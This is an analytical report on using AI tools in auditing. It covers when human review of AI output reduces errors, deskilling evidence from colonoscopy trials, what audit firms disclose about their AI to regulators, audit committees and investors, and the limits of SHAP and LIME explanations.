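A later experiment with auditors fits this pattern. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* reports that novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it, while experienced auditors with it did best. Listing risks is open-ended, and a person can add good ideas without first spotting a mistake. The experiment therefore supports giving auditors the tool but doesn't show how well they would review its work.

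Experience had a different effect in a medical trial of AI that looks for polyps, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 Norwegian doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Software marked possible polyps on the screen as they worked. Among less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. Experienced doctors showed no significant change.

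Results varied greatly across the pooled experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular audit test. Participants ranged from doctors to people doing paid online tasks, although the type of participant made no significant difference. Most experiments also used AI systems that predate current language models. Review did harm when the AI was better than the reviewer, which would happen more often with a more accurate model.

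### The break-even point

A short calculation shows when review reduces errors. Let e be the model's error rate, d the share of its errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. As a share of all outputs, the reviewer removes d × e errors and adds f × (1 − e) new ones. Review therefore reduces the total only if

d × e > f × (1 − e)

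Dividing both sides by e gives the catch rate at which review breaks even:

d = f × (1 − e) ÷ e

Suppose an agent checks 10,000 items with an error rate of 2%, and a reviewer wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs. The agent makes 200 errors, and the reviewer adds 98 more by changing some of the 9,800 correct outputs. If the reviewer catches 80% of the agent's errors, 40 remain, for a total of 138 after review. If the reviewer catches only 30%, 140 remain and the total is 238, which is worse than no review. The reviewer has to catch 49% of the agent's errors to offset the 98 that review adds.

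The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, keeping f at 1%.

| Model's error rate | Errors before review | After review, d = 80% | After review, d = 30% | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 195 | 445 | 19% |
| 2% | 200 | 138 | 238 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 119 | 169 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 110 | 135 | None |

At an error rate of 0.5%, even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than they removed, making about 100 new mistakes while correcting 50. With a catch rate of 80%, review would reduce errors only if f, the share of the agent's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules, fell below about 0.4%.

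Near the break-even point, a small change in a reviewer's behaviour can make review harmful. Suppose managers normally catch 50% of errors, and calling the AI system an employee cuts that by 16%, to 42%. With an error rate of 2% and f at 1%, the total after review would rise from 198 errors to 214, compared with 200 without review.

The same reasoning gives minimum values for the bird and hotel experiments. With birds, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. Since people may also have spoiled some correct answers, they must have fixed at least 17 ÷ 27, or 63%, of the AI system's errors. With hotel reviews, the error rate rose from 27% to 31%, so people must have spoiled at least 4 ÷ 73, or 5.5%, of its correct answers. In an audit test where the agent was right 98% of the time, an f of 5.5% would add about 5.4 errors per 100 answers, more than the 2 the agent made.

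### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, although wrongly rejecting a match usually does less harm than missing a misstatement. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful change, the condition becomes 10 × d × e > f × (1 − e). At an error rate of 0.5%, review would then be worthwhile even if reviewers caught only 20% of the model's errors.

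But some wrongful changes do as much harm as a missed error. If an agent correctly flags a payment as suspicious and the reviewer dismisses the flag as ordinary business complexity, the problem is missed even though the agent found it. A firm should therefore count wrongly dismissed warnings separately from wrongly rejected matches.

Reviewers also notice things that nobody asked the model to look for. An auditor confirming the amount on an invoice may recognise the supplier's address as the finance director's home. The model compared the amounts correctly, so this doesn't count towards d, but it could matter more than all the errors the reviewers correct. This is a good reason to have people read some of the documents, though not to have them repeat every comparison.

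Both d and f depend on the reviewer, the time available and the type of error, and they may change as people get used to the tool. A reviewer who caught 80% of errors during a trial may catch a much smaller share in the third year of using an agent that is nearly always right.

### Whether experienced people keep their skills

People who stop doing a task themselves may lose the skill they need to check it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopies, the camera examinations in the Norwegian trial. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. Doctors used the software in some examinations but not others, so the researchers could see how they performed without it after they had got used to it.

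The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations done before the AI software was introduced and in 22.4% of those done in the three months after they started using it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

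A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other things at the centres may also have changed. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may have been mostly less serious.

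The Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. After the software was removed, experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 27.2% of examinations, compared with 28.3% before it was introduced. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one were 0.93 times as high as before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This result is consistent with either no change or a moderate loss of skill.

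The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. After adjustment for age and sex, the Polish figure was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89 that overlaps the Norwegian one. The studies also measured different growths, and the doctors worked in different situations. The Polish doctors worked both with and without AI during the same months, and may have paid less attention on days without it because they had come to expect its help. The Norwegian doctors had lost the software altogether. An audit team that uses an agent for some tests but not others is in a situation closer to that of the Polish doctors.

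Neither result transfers easily to auditing. A doctor may look for polyps hundreds of times a year, whereas an auditor may challenge only a few impairment forecasts and might never learn whether those challenges were right. An auditor whose skill is fading therefore has fewer chances to practise it and less feedback to notice the decline. But checking a forecast also depends on knowledge of accounting and business, which may fade more slowly than visual attention. Nobody has yet run a comparable study of auditors before and after they started using AI.

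### How junior auditors learn

Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, point out that auditors learn judgement on the job, starting with the early-career tasks that firms are most likely to automate. A trainee who vouches 400 expenses by hand sees what ordinary invoices look like and may then notice an odd one. If an agent produces the finished working paper instead, the trainee has to recognise the odd invoice without that experience.

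Holmstrom and Peters also expect generative AI to affect auditors' motivation. They predict that handing work to AI makes auditors feel less competent and less in control, and that this harms their judgement on the next task, even if they do that task by hand. They designed two experiments in which auditors either work on a loan-loss allowance themselves or have AI do it. Their paper is a proposal and reports no results.

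Research outside auditing offers some support for the concern about learning. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on people who use language models for office tasks. Fluent assistance made them feel that they understood a great deal, but they learned the least. A trainee in that position would review the model's work poorly and probably wouldn't realize it.

The English accountancy body ICAEW gave three chatbots audit planning tasks for a fictional company. According to its report, *Testing Gen AI platforms*, one chatbot did not identify that a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff might mean weak controls. It also assumed that a long relationship with the auditor meant lower risk. Newer models may do better. But reviewers can catch this sort of omission only if they already know why staff turnover matters, and many auditors learn that by working with a client whose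 finance staff keep leaving.

Medical evidence is more encouraging about trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with AI detection software with others trained conventionally. Those trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, although the study covered only six doctors. A commentary on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also describes its results as reassuring. Software that marks a polyp shows a trainee what to look for during the examination. Trainees don't get this guidance when an agent vouches expenses overnight, so the way a firm introduces a tool may matter as much as the tool's accuracy.

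Firms may also hire fewer trainees. *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* uses a large set of employee résumés to measure how many AI specialists audit firms employed. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in different fields, the study found that firms that invested in AI had better audit quality and charged lower fees, but also displaced staff, particularly juniors.

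That study counted specialists in older techniques such as machine learning, so it can't show how agents will affect hiring. Its findings on quality and staffing can both hold, at least for a while, because a firm can replace trainees with software and still have plenty of experienced reviewers who trained before the change.

### Time and fees

Even a skilled reviewer needs time to check. In *Study on the Potential Utilization of Generative AI in Audit Practices*, a discussion paper from the research institute of Japan's financial regulator, Noma (2025) expects generative AI to ease the shortage of audit resources by making the work more efficient, but warns that it could also harm auditors' performance. Firms decide on commercial grounds whether to use the time saved for better review or for lower prices.

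Suppose a test used to take 40 hours to prepare and five to review. With an agent, preparation takes four hours, but a careful review takes 20, because the reviewer has to go back to the original documents. The total falls from 45 hours to 24, a saving of nearly half. If the firm has already promised the client a price based on a 60% saving, the budget is 18 hours. The agent's four hours are hard to reduce, so 14 are left for the review, and the reviewer has to skip 30% of the checking.

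In the break-even calculation, skipping part of the review lowers d. If a full review would have caught 60% of the agent's errors, and the reviewer skips 30% of items at random, the catch rate falls to 42%. The reviewer also spoils fewer correct outputs, because nobody can wrongly change an output without looking at it, so a shorter review isn't necessarily harmful. It becomes harmful if the reviewer rushes through all the items, because d may then fall while f stays the same or rises.

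The lower fees in the résumé study don't show that firms cut review, since quality improved at the same time. But those savings came from tools that mostly helped people with their analysis. When an agent drafts the working paper, review makes up more of the remaining human work, so a firm that lowers its fees has less work outside review to cut.

### What improves review

The best-supported improvement is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI system's recommendation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide first. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, because they make people think when it would be easy not to.

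The experiment in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* confirms earlier findings that audit staff assess risks less accurately when the working paper already contains last year's answers. A risk assessment drafted by an agent could have the same effect, and might be more persuasive than last year's answers because the agent wrote it for the current audit.

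Deciding before seeing the agent's answer makes more sense for a few important judgements than for all 400 of its comparisons. The FRC already suggests this for AI-drafted lists of risks. A manager could also spend 20 minutes writing down the adjustment the evidence seems to support before opening the agent's draft. The audit file would then show whether the manager changed their mind after reading the draft, and why. This should make the manager less tempted to accept the agent's draft uncritically. It may not help an auditor who dismisses AI evidence too readily, and could make that auditor more attached to their first opinion.

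Tools can also point reviewers towards likely mistakes. Fortune (2024) describes an experiment in which the consulting firm Accenture highlighted possible errors in AI-generated text. Heavy highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down, and a moderate amount seemed to best balance accuracy and speed. The method depends on accurate highlighting, because readers may check a passage even less carefully if the software has failed to mark an error in it.

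A firm could also make disagreement easier by letting reviewers flag a doubtful item with one click and having someone else resolve it. This may help because participants in *Bias in the Loop* accepted more errors when they had to enter a correction. However, easier flagging may also lead reviewers to question more correct outputs.

Noticing an error helps only if the reviewer mentions it. *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me* reports an experiment in which auditors were more likely to speak up about an audit issue when they used a generative AI chatbot, especially if they worked remotely. Chatbots may therefore help hesitant junior auditors report errors, including those made by similar AI tools.

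Firms could also give people and AI separate parts of a task instead of having people approve everything. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled did this. On average, the combination did better than either people or AI alone (g = 0.22), but the result was far too uncertain to show whether dividing the work helps.

A firm can test any of these measures by planting errors in copies of finished audit files and giving them to its own reviewers. The test has to be fairly large, because small samples give imprecise results. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, a range that includes the 49% needed to break even in the earlier example. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%, which is enough to conclude that this review would do more good than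 harm, provided that f is 1%. To check f, the firm also needs to include many correct outputs, because wrong changes at that rate would be too rare to measure in a small sample.

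## Who needs to know what about an audit firm's AI?

An audit firm that tests its own tools and reviewers learns a lot that outsiders can't see. How much the firm should share depends on what the recipient has to decide. An auditor deciding whether to rely on a list of lease terms needs different information from a shareholder deciding whether to vote for the auditor's reappointment. The firm can't share some of the most useful facts because the company that built the model doesn't disclose them.

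### The audit team

The audit team has to decide whether an output is good enough for a particular purpose, so it needs to know what the tool is for, what information went into it, how it tends to fail and which documents support the output.

The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) requires accountants who intend to use the output of technology to determine whether it is appropriate for the intended purpose. This requirement is among the technology provisions in IESBA's *Final Pronouncement* (2023), which took effect in December 2024. The code lists factors to consider, such as whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, and whether the accountant can understand and explain it or has access to an expert who can. The code takes effect through national adoption. Australia's ethics board issued matching revisions in June 2024, according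 to APESB's *Technology*.

The code treats being able to explain the technology as a factor to weigh, not a condition, so it doesn't automatically rule out an opaque language model. An accountant can also explain why a tool suits a task without being able to explain the model inside it. For example, an auditor might know that a tool extracts fixed rents accurately but often misses rents that depend on a shop's sales.

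Until the IAASB finalises its proposed revision of ISA 500, audit teams use the existing evidence standard and the ethics code to decide whether to rely on a tool's output.

### How much explanation is enough

Under the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), auditors need to be able to explain a tool's behaviour or decisions, but not the inner mechanics of the model. For tools that use neural networks, an approximate explanation may be enough. Software may produce the explanation afterwards, by estimating how the inputs influenced the output.

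Some uses of AI need little explanation. If a tool turns scanned invoices into text, an auditor can compare the text with the scan. But if a tool ranks a bank's 5,000 business loans by the chance that the borrower won't repay, the auditor needs to know why a loan ranks near the top, because a history of late payments calls for different checks from an out-of-date property valuation. The FRC uses similar reasoning in its example of a tool that scores journal entries.

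Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, asks for more in *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025). It says auditors should understand and review the data and logic that a model uses, and the tool should produce an audit trail showing both. The board's reason, a good one, is that auditors may be unable to challenge a company's figures if they can't explain what the tool did. For example, a finance director who hears that the allowance for bad loans is £3 million too low will ask why, and the auditor will need to give a better reason than that the model flagged it.

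Taken literally, the Australian advice would exclude most language models from important work. The AUASB acknowledges that understanding how a black-box tool reaches its output may be impracticable. The FRC's approach is easier to apply and would often serve the same purpose. For example, the auditor could tell the finance director that the estimate rose because customers in one region have been paying later, and show the payment records. They could argue about those records without knowing how the model weighed them. Neither the British nor the Australian document is binding.

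### The firm's central reviewers

Central reviewers decide whether teams may use a tool, for which tasks, and when to withdraw it. They need more technical detail than the audit team. ISQM 1 already requires the firm to document how it responds to risks to quality. For AI tools, the FRC suggests that the central record include the reasons for choosing the model, the source of any training and test data, the legal basis for using that data, certification results, and the history of approved and retired versions.

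In a global network, some of this information may be in another country. When the FRC reviewed the six largest firms in 2025, some UK firms did their own full certification of tools that their global network had already certified, while others did no further testing. Relying on the global tests avoids duplication, but it may leave UK reviewers unsure whether anyone considered British rules on data confidentiality.

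Some firms also exempted a tool from central certification if only a few audit teams used it, and left those teams to certify it themselves. IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) lists the related problem that teams may bring in their own tools without the firm's prior approval as tools become cheaper and easier to obtain. Central reviewers can't test or withdraw a tool they don't know about. The remaining IAASB guides will cover approval and monitoring, but only as advice.

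### What vendors keep to themselves

Central reviewers can't learn everything they might want to know about another company's model. The vendor withholds the training data and perhaps the internal logic, and it may update the model continuously without giving customers a version number for each change.

Vendors hold back technical details to protect their intellectual property. The IAASB says this affects smaller audit firms most, since they buy more of their tools, and makes some of their leaders reluctant to buy any for fear of regulatory scrutiny. Large firms build more tools themselves, but often on top of outside models, so they have the same problem with those models. The FRC doesn't think missing information rules out using a model, though the firm may have to do more testing.

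**Testing** shows how the tool behaved on the test documents. But a firm that doesn't know what was in the training data can't tell whether the model had already processed those documents. Suppose a tool reads 200 published annual reports and identifies 98% of the problems that later came to light. If the training data included the reports and the news coverage that followed, the tool may do much worse on this year's unpublished accounts. Testing on private documents, with the clients' permission, reduces this risk, but it can't show how the tool will handle kinds of documents missing from the tests. If a firm trains the model further on its own material, the vendor's tests may also no longer apply, because they covered a different version.

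**Version control** means recording which version of a tool is in use and deciding when to accept a new one. A version number identifies a model but doesn't reveal what the vendor changed, and some tools have no identifiable versions. The FRC expects a firm that uses a tool without identifiable versions to document how it ensures the tool remains suitable.

A firm can check whether an AI tool has changed by repeating the same test regularly, but a small test can easily miss a change. Suppose a tool normally misses 2% of termination clauses, and an unannounced update doubles that to 4%. The firm reruns the tool on 200 known clauses and investigates if it misses eight or more. This test would detect the change only about 55% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in about 5% of reruns when nothing had changed. With 1,000 clauses and a threshold of 28 misses, the firm would detect the change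 about 98% of the time, with a similar rate of false alarms.

In **independent assurance**, an outside expert examines the tool or the vendor and reports an opinion. The expert may see material that the vendor won't show its customers. But the opinion helps only if it covers the relevant risk. For example, a favourable report on a vendor's defences against cyberattacks provides no evidence that its model reads contracts accurately.

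Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, said in the institute's *FRC publishes landmark guidance on the uses of AI for audit* (2025) that independent assurance reports were not yet available for foundation models, the general-purpose models that many audit tools are built on. She added that firms would need to understand where a developer's responsibilities end and their own begin. Even a good report on a foundation model would not show how well the model works inside a particular firm's tool, with that firm's prompts and documents. The FRC accepts that firms may therefore also want to run their own tests.

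### The inspector and the audit file

Inspectors have to decide whether the audit team had enough evidence for its opinion and whether the firm's quality system works. They arrive after the audit is over, so they depend heavily on records, and spoken explanations aren't enough on their own. ISA 230, the international standard on documentation, requires a file that lets an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work, the evidence and the significant conclusions.

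Under ISA 230, an experienced auditor is someone who understands auditing, the relevant law and the company's industry. The definition doesn't mention machine learning, so the file should explain the tool's contribution in terms any competent auditor would follow. According to CalCPA, just noting that the team used an AI tool doesn't meet the equivalent American standard for private companies. IAASB's *Audit Documentation When Using Automated Tools and Techniques* helps auditors apply ISA 230 to such tools but doesn't change the standard.

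The FRC divides the record between the firm's central files and the audit file. Most of the description of a tool belongs in the central files if hundreds of teams use it, but more belongs on the audit file if one team has adapted the tool for one client.

Suppose the auditor of a shipping company asks a language model to research new environmental rules that might reduce the value of the company's ships. The model returns 12 statements, each with a source, and the auditor reads all 12 sources. Following the FRC's general scheme, the firm might divide the record like this:

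| Subject | Central files | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and which research questions it suits | Why the auditor used it to research shipping rules |
| Version | Approved versions and their dates | The version used, unless the software blocks unapproved ones |
| Reliability | Certification tests and training for staff | Evidence of approval, if the firm hasn't approved the tool for every audit |
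| Inputs | The source of the data used to test the tool | The auditor's prompt and any documents supplied with it |
| Results | Guidance on interpreting the output | The sources, the auditor's conclusions and their effect on the risk assessment |

The FRC accepts that the firm may document less about the tool than this, because the auditor checked every statement against its source. The evidence now comes from the 12 sources, and it matters little whether a model or a colleague suggested them.

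However, checking sources can't reveal what the model left out. If the model missed a thirteenth rule that would force the company to scrap half its fleet, all 12 checks would still succeed. An auditor who relies on the list being complete therefore needs other evidence that it is, such as a comparison with the shipping regulator's own list of new rules, and should record that evidence in the audit file.

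The FRC's two examples from 2026 also show that what auditors record in the audit file depends on how they use the tool. When a model summarises board minutes that the auditors read anyway, they record that they used it to focus their reading, and how the output affected their further work and conclusions. When a tool selects contracts for testing, they also record whether the audit met the criteria for using the tool, which contracts it selected, which signs of risk those contracts contained, and what tests the auditors then performed.

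When a team runs a tool several times, the FRC lets the auditor decide whether to document every run or only the last. Suppose a model finds a penalty clause in a major contract, the auditor rewords the prompt, and the model then finds none. A file with only the final run would give the inspector no reason to read the contract. For significant matters, ISA 230 limits the auditor's discretion by requiring auditors to document how they dealt with information that was inconsistent with their final conclusion.

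The inspector may be unable to repeat the test because the vendor may have changed or retired the model by then. Even the same model can produce a different answer on a second run. The saved prompt and output are therefore more important than a saved spreadsheet result, which anyone can recalculate from the formula.

The FRC also warns against recording too much, because documentation takes time away from work that could do more for audit quality. A team that only asks a chatbot about the firm's methodology may not need to mention the chatbot in the audit file.

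### The audited entity and its audit committee

The audited entity has to decide whether it is comfortable with its data going into the auditor's tools. Its audit committee has to judge whether the auditor does good work for a reasonable fee. The committee would benefit from knowing which parts of the audit depend on AI, who checks the results and where the entity's data goes.

Existing rules provide only some of this information. For companies listed in the United States, PCAOB's *AS 1301* requires the auditor to establish the terms of the audit with the audit committee and record them in an engagement letter. The auditor must also describe the overall audit strategy, which, according to the PCAOB staff publication *Audit Focus*, includes the names, locations and planned responsibilities of outside firms and people who perform audit procedures.

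An AI agent is neither a firm nor a person, so the requirement to name outside participants doesn't clearly cover it. The audit committee would learn the name of a small accounting firm in another city that vouched 400 expenses, but if an agent did the same work, the committee might hear of it only in a general discussion of strategy, or if someone asked.

The international standard ISA 210 requires an audit engagement letter to set out the objective and scope of the audit, the responsibilities of both sides and the expected form of the report. It does not require the letter to cover the auditor's software. A client can still ask for a clause on AI, and a client worried about its data has good reason to request one.

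The IESBA code comes closer to a duty of disclosure. It requires accountants, where appropriate, to make clients and other users of their services aware of the services' limitations and to explain the implications. "Where appropriate" leaves plenty of room for judgement. An auditor could reasonably decide that a tool's weaknesses don't limit the audit if other tests make up for them.

Audit committees can also ask for more than the rules require. CAQ (2024) lists questions about generative AI that they can put to management and the auditor. It also cites a survey in which 66% of respondents said their audit committee had spent too little time discussing AI governance in the previous year.

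In the UK, the audit committee chair receives some information that investors don't. The FRC reports its inspection findings privately to the chair and the audit firm. It then publishes them in anonymised form, because the law requires individual inspection reports to stay confidential, according to the FRC's *Key findings and good practice* (2025). If an inspector criticised a team for relying on a faulty tool, the chair would know, but shareholders might read about the problem without learning that it occurred in their own company's audit.

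### Investors

Investors decide how far to trust the accounts, and shareholders in many countries vote on the auditor's appointment. The audit report contains limited information about the auditor's methods. For listed companies, ISA 701 requires the report to describe the most significant matters in the audit and how the auditor addressed them. An auditor could mention an AI tool there, but the standard lets the auditor judge how much detail to give.

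A short statement about AI could mislead investors. Suppose two firms each report that they used AI to test 100% of a retailer's sales. One matched every sale to a bank receipt, while the other only scored each sale for unusual features. Investors couldn't tell the difference, and might assume that both audits had checked everything. They would learn more if the firms explained what the test was meant to establish and what the auditors did about the exceptions.

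The IAASB is aware that technology may raise expectations about how much assurance an audit provides. In its May 2025 catalogue, it gave this issue low priority and planned only to gather more information. The board has invited investors to comment on its proposed standards on evidence, according to Accounting Today's *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*. But those standards concern how auditors collect and evaluate evidence, so even a strong response from investors wouldn't lead directly to new disclosures in the audit report.

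### Reasons to withhold information

An audit firm sometimes has good reason to withhold details about its AI tools. A detailed account of how it tested one could reveal confidential information about the clients whose contracts it used. Under the IESBA code, an accountant generally needs a client's authorisation before using its confidential information to develop technology. The code suggests telling the client why the information will be used and whether anyone will be able to identify the client.

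Confidentiality can also be a reason to disclose more to the client. The IAASB notes that companies' worries about data security can limit what auditors can analyse. A client may be more willing to hand over its full sales records if it knows where the auditor will store them and whether the model's vendor can see them. The AUASB advises that tools should ideally not send information outside the firm, which is difficult to follow if the model runs on a vendor's computers.

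Another reason for secrecy is that a dishonest manager who knows exactly what a fraud test looks for can try to evade it. Auditing standards already require auditors to include some unpredictability in their tests for this reason. In the application material to ISA 260, the standard on communicating with a company's board, the IAASB also warns that describing detailed procedures may make them too predictable.

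AI tools could make such leaks more damaging. A leaked plan for a surprise check affects one audit, but a firm may use the same tool with similar settings on thousands of audits. The firm can still tell an audit committee what the tool is for, how well it performed in testing and who follows up the results, without revealing the detailed criteria.

A firm could also use the risk of evasion as an excuse to hide a poor tool. Inspectors are the best protection against this, because they can examine the tool's detailed settings and test results without sharing them with the audited company's managers.

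## How far can explanations of a model be trusted?

Many audit tools give reasons for their results. An anomaly detector usually lists the features of a journal entry that raised the entry's score, such as the amount and the hour of posting. A language model writes its reasons in sentences. Auditors can use either kind to decide what to check next, but the stated reasons may not be what produced the result, and even when they are, the result can be wrong.

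### Dividing up a score

Feature attribution divides a model's output for a single case among the model's inputs. A widely used method is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's score for this case and its average score. The contribution of feature i is

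φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the size of that set. v(S) is the score the model would give if it had only the features in S. The last bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added to S. The formula weights these changes and sums them over every possible S, so that the result is the average change over all the orders in which the features could be added.

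Suppose a detector uses only two features of a journal entry, its amount and its posting hour:

| Features the model has | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Amount alone | 0.20 |
| Posting hour alone | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Adding the amount first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, a change of 0.10. Adding it second raises the score from 0.30 to 0.90, a change of 0.60. The amount's contribution is the average of these two changes, 0.35. The posting hour raises the score by 0.20 if added first and 0.70 if added second, so its contribution is 0.45.

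The two contributions add up to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only method of this additive kind that always adds up this way and has two other reasonable properties. One is consistency, which means that a feature's contribution never falls when a change to the model gives that feature more effect.

But the contributions don't show the most important fact about this entry, which is that the combination of amount and hour accounts for more than 60% of the rise. The amount alone adds 0.10 and the hour alone adds 0.20. The other 0.50 appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally, adding 0.25 to each feature. An auditor who sees 0.35 and 0.45 might check the amount and the hour separately, when the better question is why somebody posted such a large entry at night.

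*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) offers a remedy, SHAP interaction values, which report the effect of each pair of features separately. For this entry, the values would be 0.10 for the amount, 0.20 for the hour and 0.50 for the combination. The paper also includes a small survey in which 34 people divided a 60-point rise in disease risk between a fever and a cough that raised the risk together. The most common answer was an equal split, which may be a fair way to share credit but doesn't help an auditor decide what to investigate.

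The number of scores needed also grows quickly, from four for two features to more than a million for 20, so software usually estimates the contributions or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), instead generates many slightly altered versions of the entry, runs the model on them, and fits a simple equation to the results. Features with large coefficients in that equation count as important. The altered versions are a sample, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of LIME, warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in the process.

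### The wrongly described journals

The FRC's 2025 guidance gives an example of how an imperfect explanation can still help. A hypothetical firm audits a listed retailer with a tool that scores journal entries, using either a statistical model or a neural network. If the firm chooses the neural network, it adds SHAP or LIME to show auditors which features made an entry look unusual. It also runs fixed rules alongside the model, because an entry posted to an inappropriate account may not look unusual if the company routinely does this.

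The tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The team checks the values and finds that they are correct. The firm's methodology also requires the team to understand why the model's flags were reasonable. If the flagged values are right, the other journals with the same description may be the unusual ones. The team checks those journals, which the tool had not flagged, and finds that their descriptions are wrong.

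For example, suppose 300 journals posted at night carry the description "store refund", but 280 of them are payments to suppliers. The 20 genuine refunds would have unusual values for that description, so the model would flag the only journals described correctly.

In the FRC's hypothetical example, the mislabelled transactions turn out to be genuine, so the team finds poor record-keeping but no fraud. The explanation is useful even though, as the FRC points out, SHAP and LIME describe the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs, not its internal processing. The team uses the explanation to decide what to investigate, then finds the evidence in the journals. However, a real team with 200 flagged entries and a deadline might well stop once it had confirmed the values.

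### Why two explanations can differ

Different attribution methods often give different reasons for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In a separate online study of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses showed that people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. An auditor with less training in these methods is unlikely to do better.

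Even a single method can explain the same score in different ways, because an attribution depends on a baseline, the data that represent a normal case. For a simple linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the baseline average. Suppose a detector adds 0.01 to the score for every £1,000, and the entry is for £60,000. If the baseline is the whole ledger, where the average entry is £20,000, the amount contributes +0.40. If the baseline is only other year-end adjustments, which average £90,000, it contributes −0.30. The entry's score is the same in both cases, but an auditor would see the amount as suspicious in the first and reassuring in the second.

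Both baselines are valid. The first helps explain why the entry stands out in the ledger, and the second helps explain why it doesn't stand out among similar entries. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) recommends choosing baseline cases that resemble the anomaly, which makes sense for electricity meters. In an audit, this choice could hide a problem if all the similar entries are fraudulent too.

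Related features cause another difficulty. Suppose every payment above £50,000 needs a director's approval. To measure how much the approver affects the model's score for a £60,000 payment, the software may score the payment with a junior clerk as the approver, which the company's system would never allow. The score for this impossible entry then affects the explanation of the real one. The software could use only realistic combinations, but that generally produces different SHAP values.

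Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that all of these methods rely on assumptions, and that anyone who reports an attribution should state the assumptions behind it. An audit firm could easily record the method and the baseline in its central files, but showing auditors the baseline next to the explanation would be more useful, for example as "high compared with all entries this year".

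### What the contributions can't predict

Auditors may want to use an explanation to work out what the model would do if a fact changed. Suppose the team learns that the system clock was wrong and someone actually posted the suspicious entry at three in the afternoon. The posting hour contributed 0.45, so it seems that the score should fall from 0.90 to 0.45. Whether it does depends on the model:

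| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither feature | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score with amount alone | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Score with posting hour alone | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Score with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SHAP contribution of amount | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SHAP contribution of posting hour | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Model A is the detector from the earlier example. Both models produce the same explanation, but changing the hour to a normal one lowers the score to 0.20 in model A and 0.45 in model B. If the firm follows up every score above 0.40, this change takes the entry off the follow-up list under model A but not under model B.

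Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is much more general. For reasonably flexible models, including typical neural networks, people who use SHAP or similar methods can't be sure of predicting how the model responds to a change in a feature any better than by random guessing. Increasing a feature with a positive contribution may not raise the score, and a feature with zero contribution may still be relevant. The theorem is about what holds for every such model, so SHAP may still work well on a particular one, but the researchers also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

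They recommend the simple alternative of deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out. An auditor who wants to know whether the corrected hour matters can enter it and look at the new score. With only two features, a tool could show all four scores, which are more informative than the two contributions.

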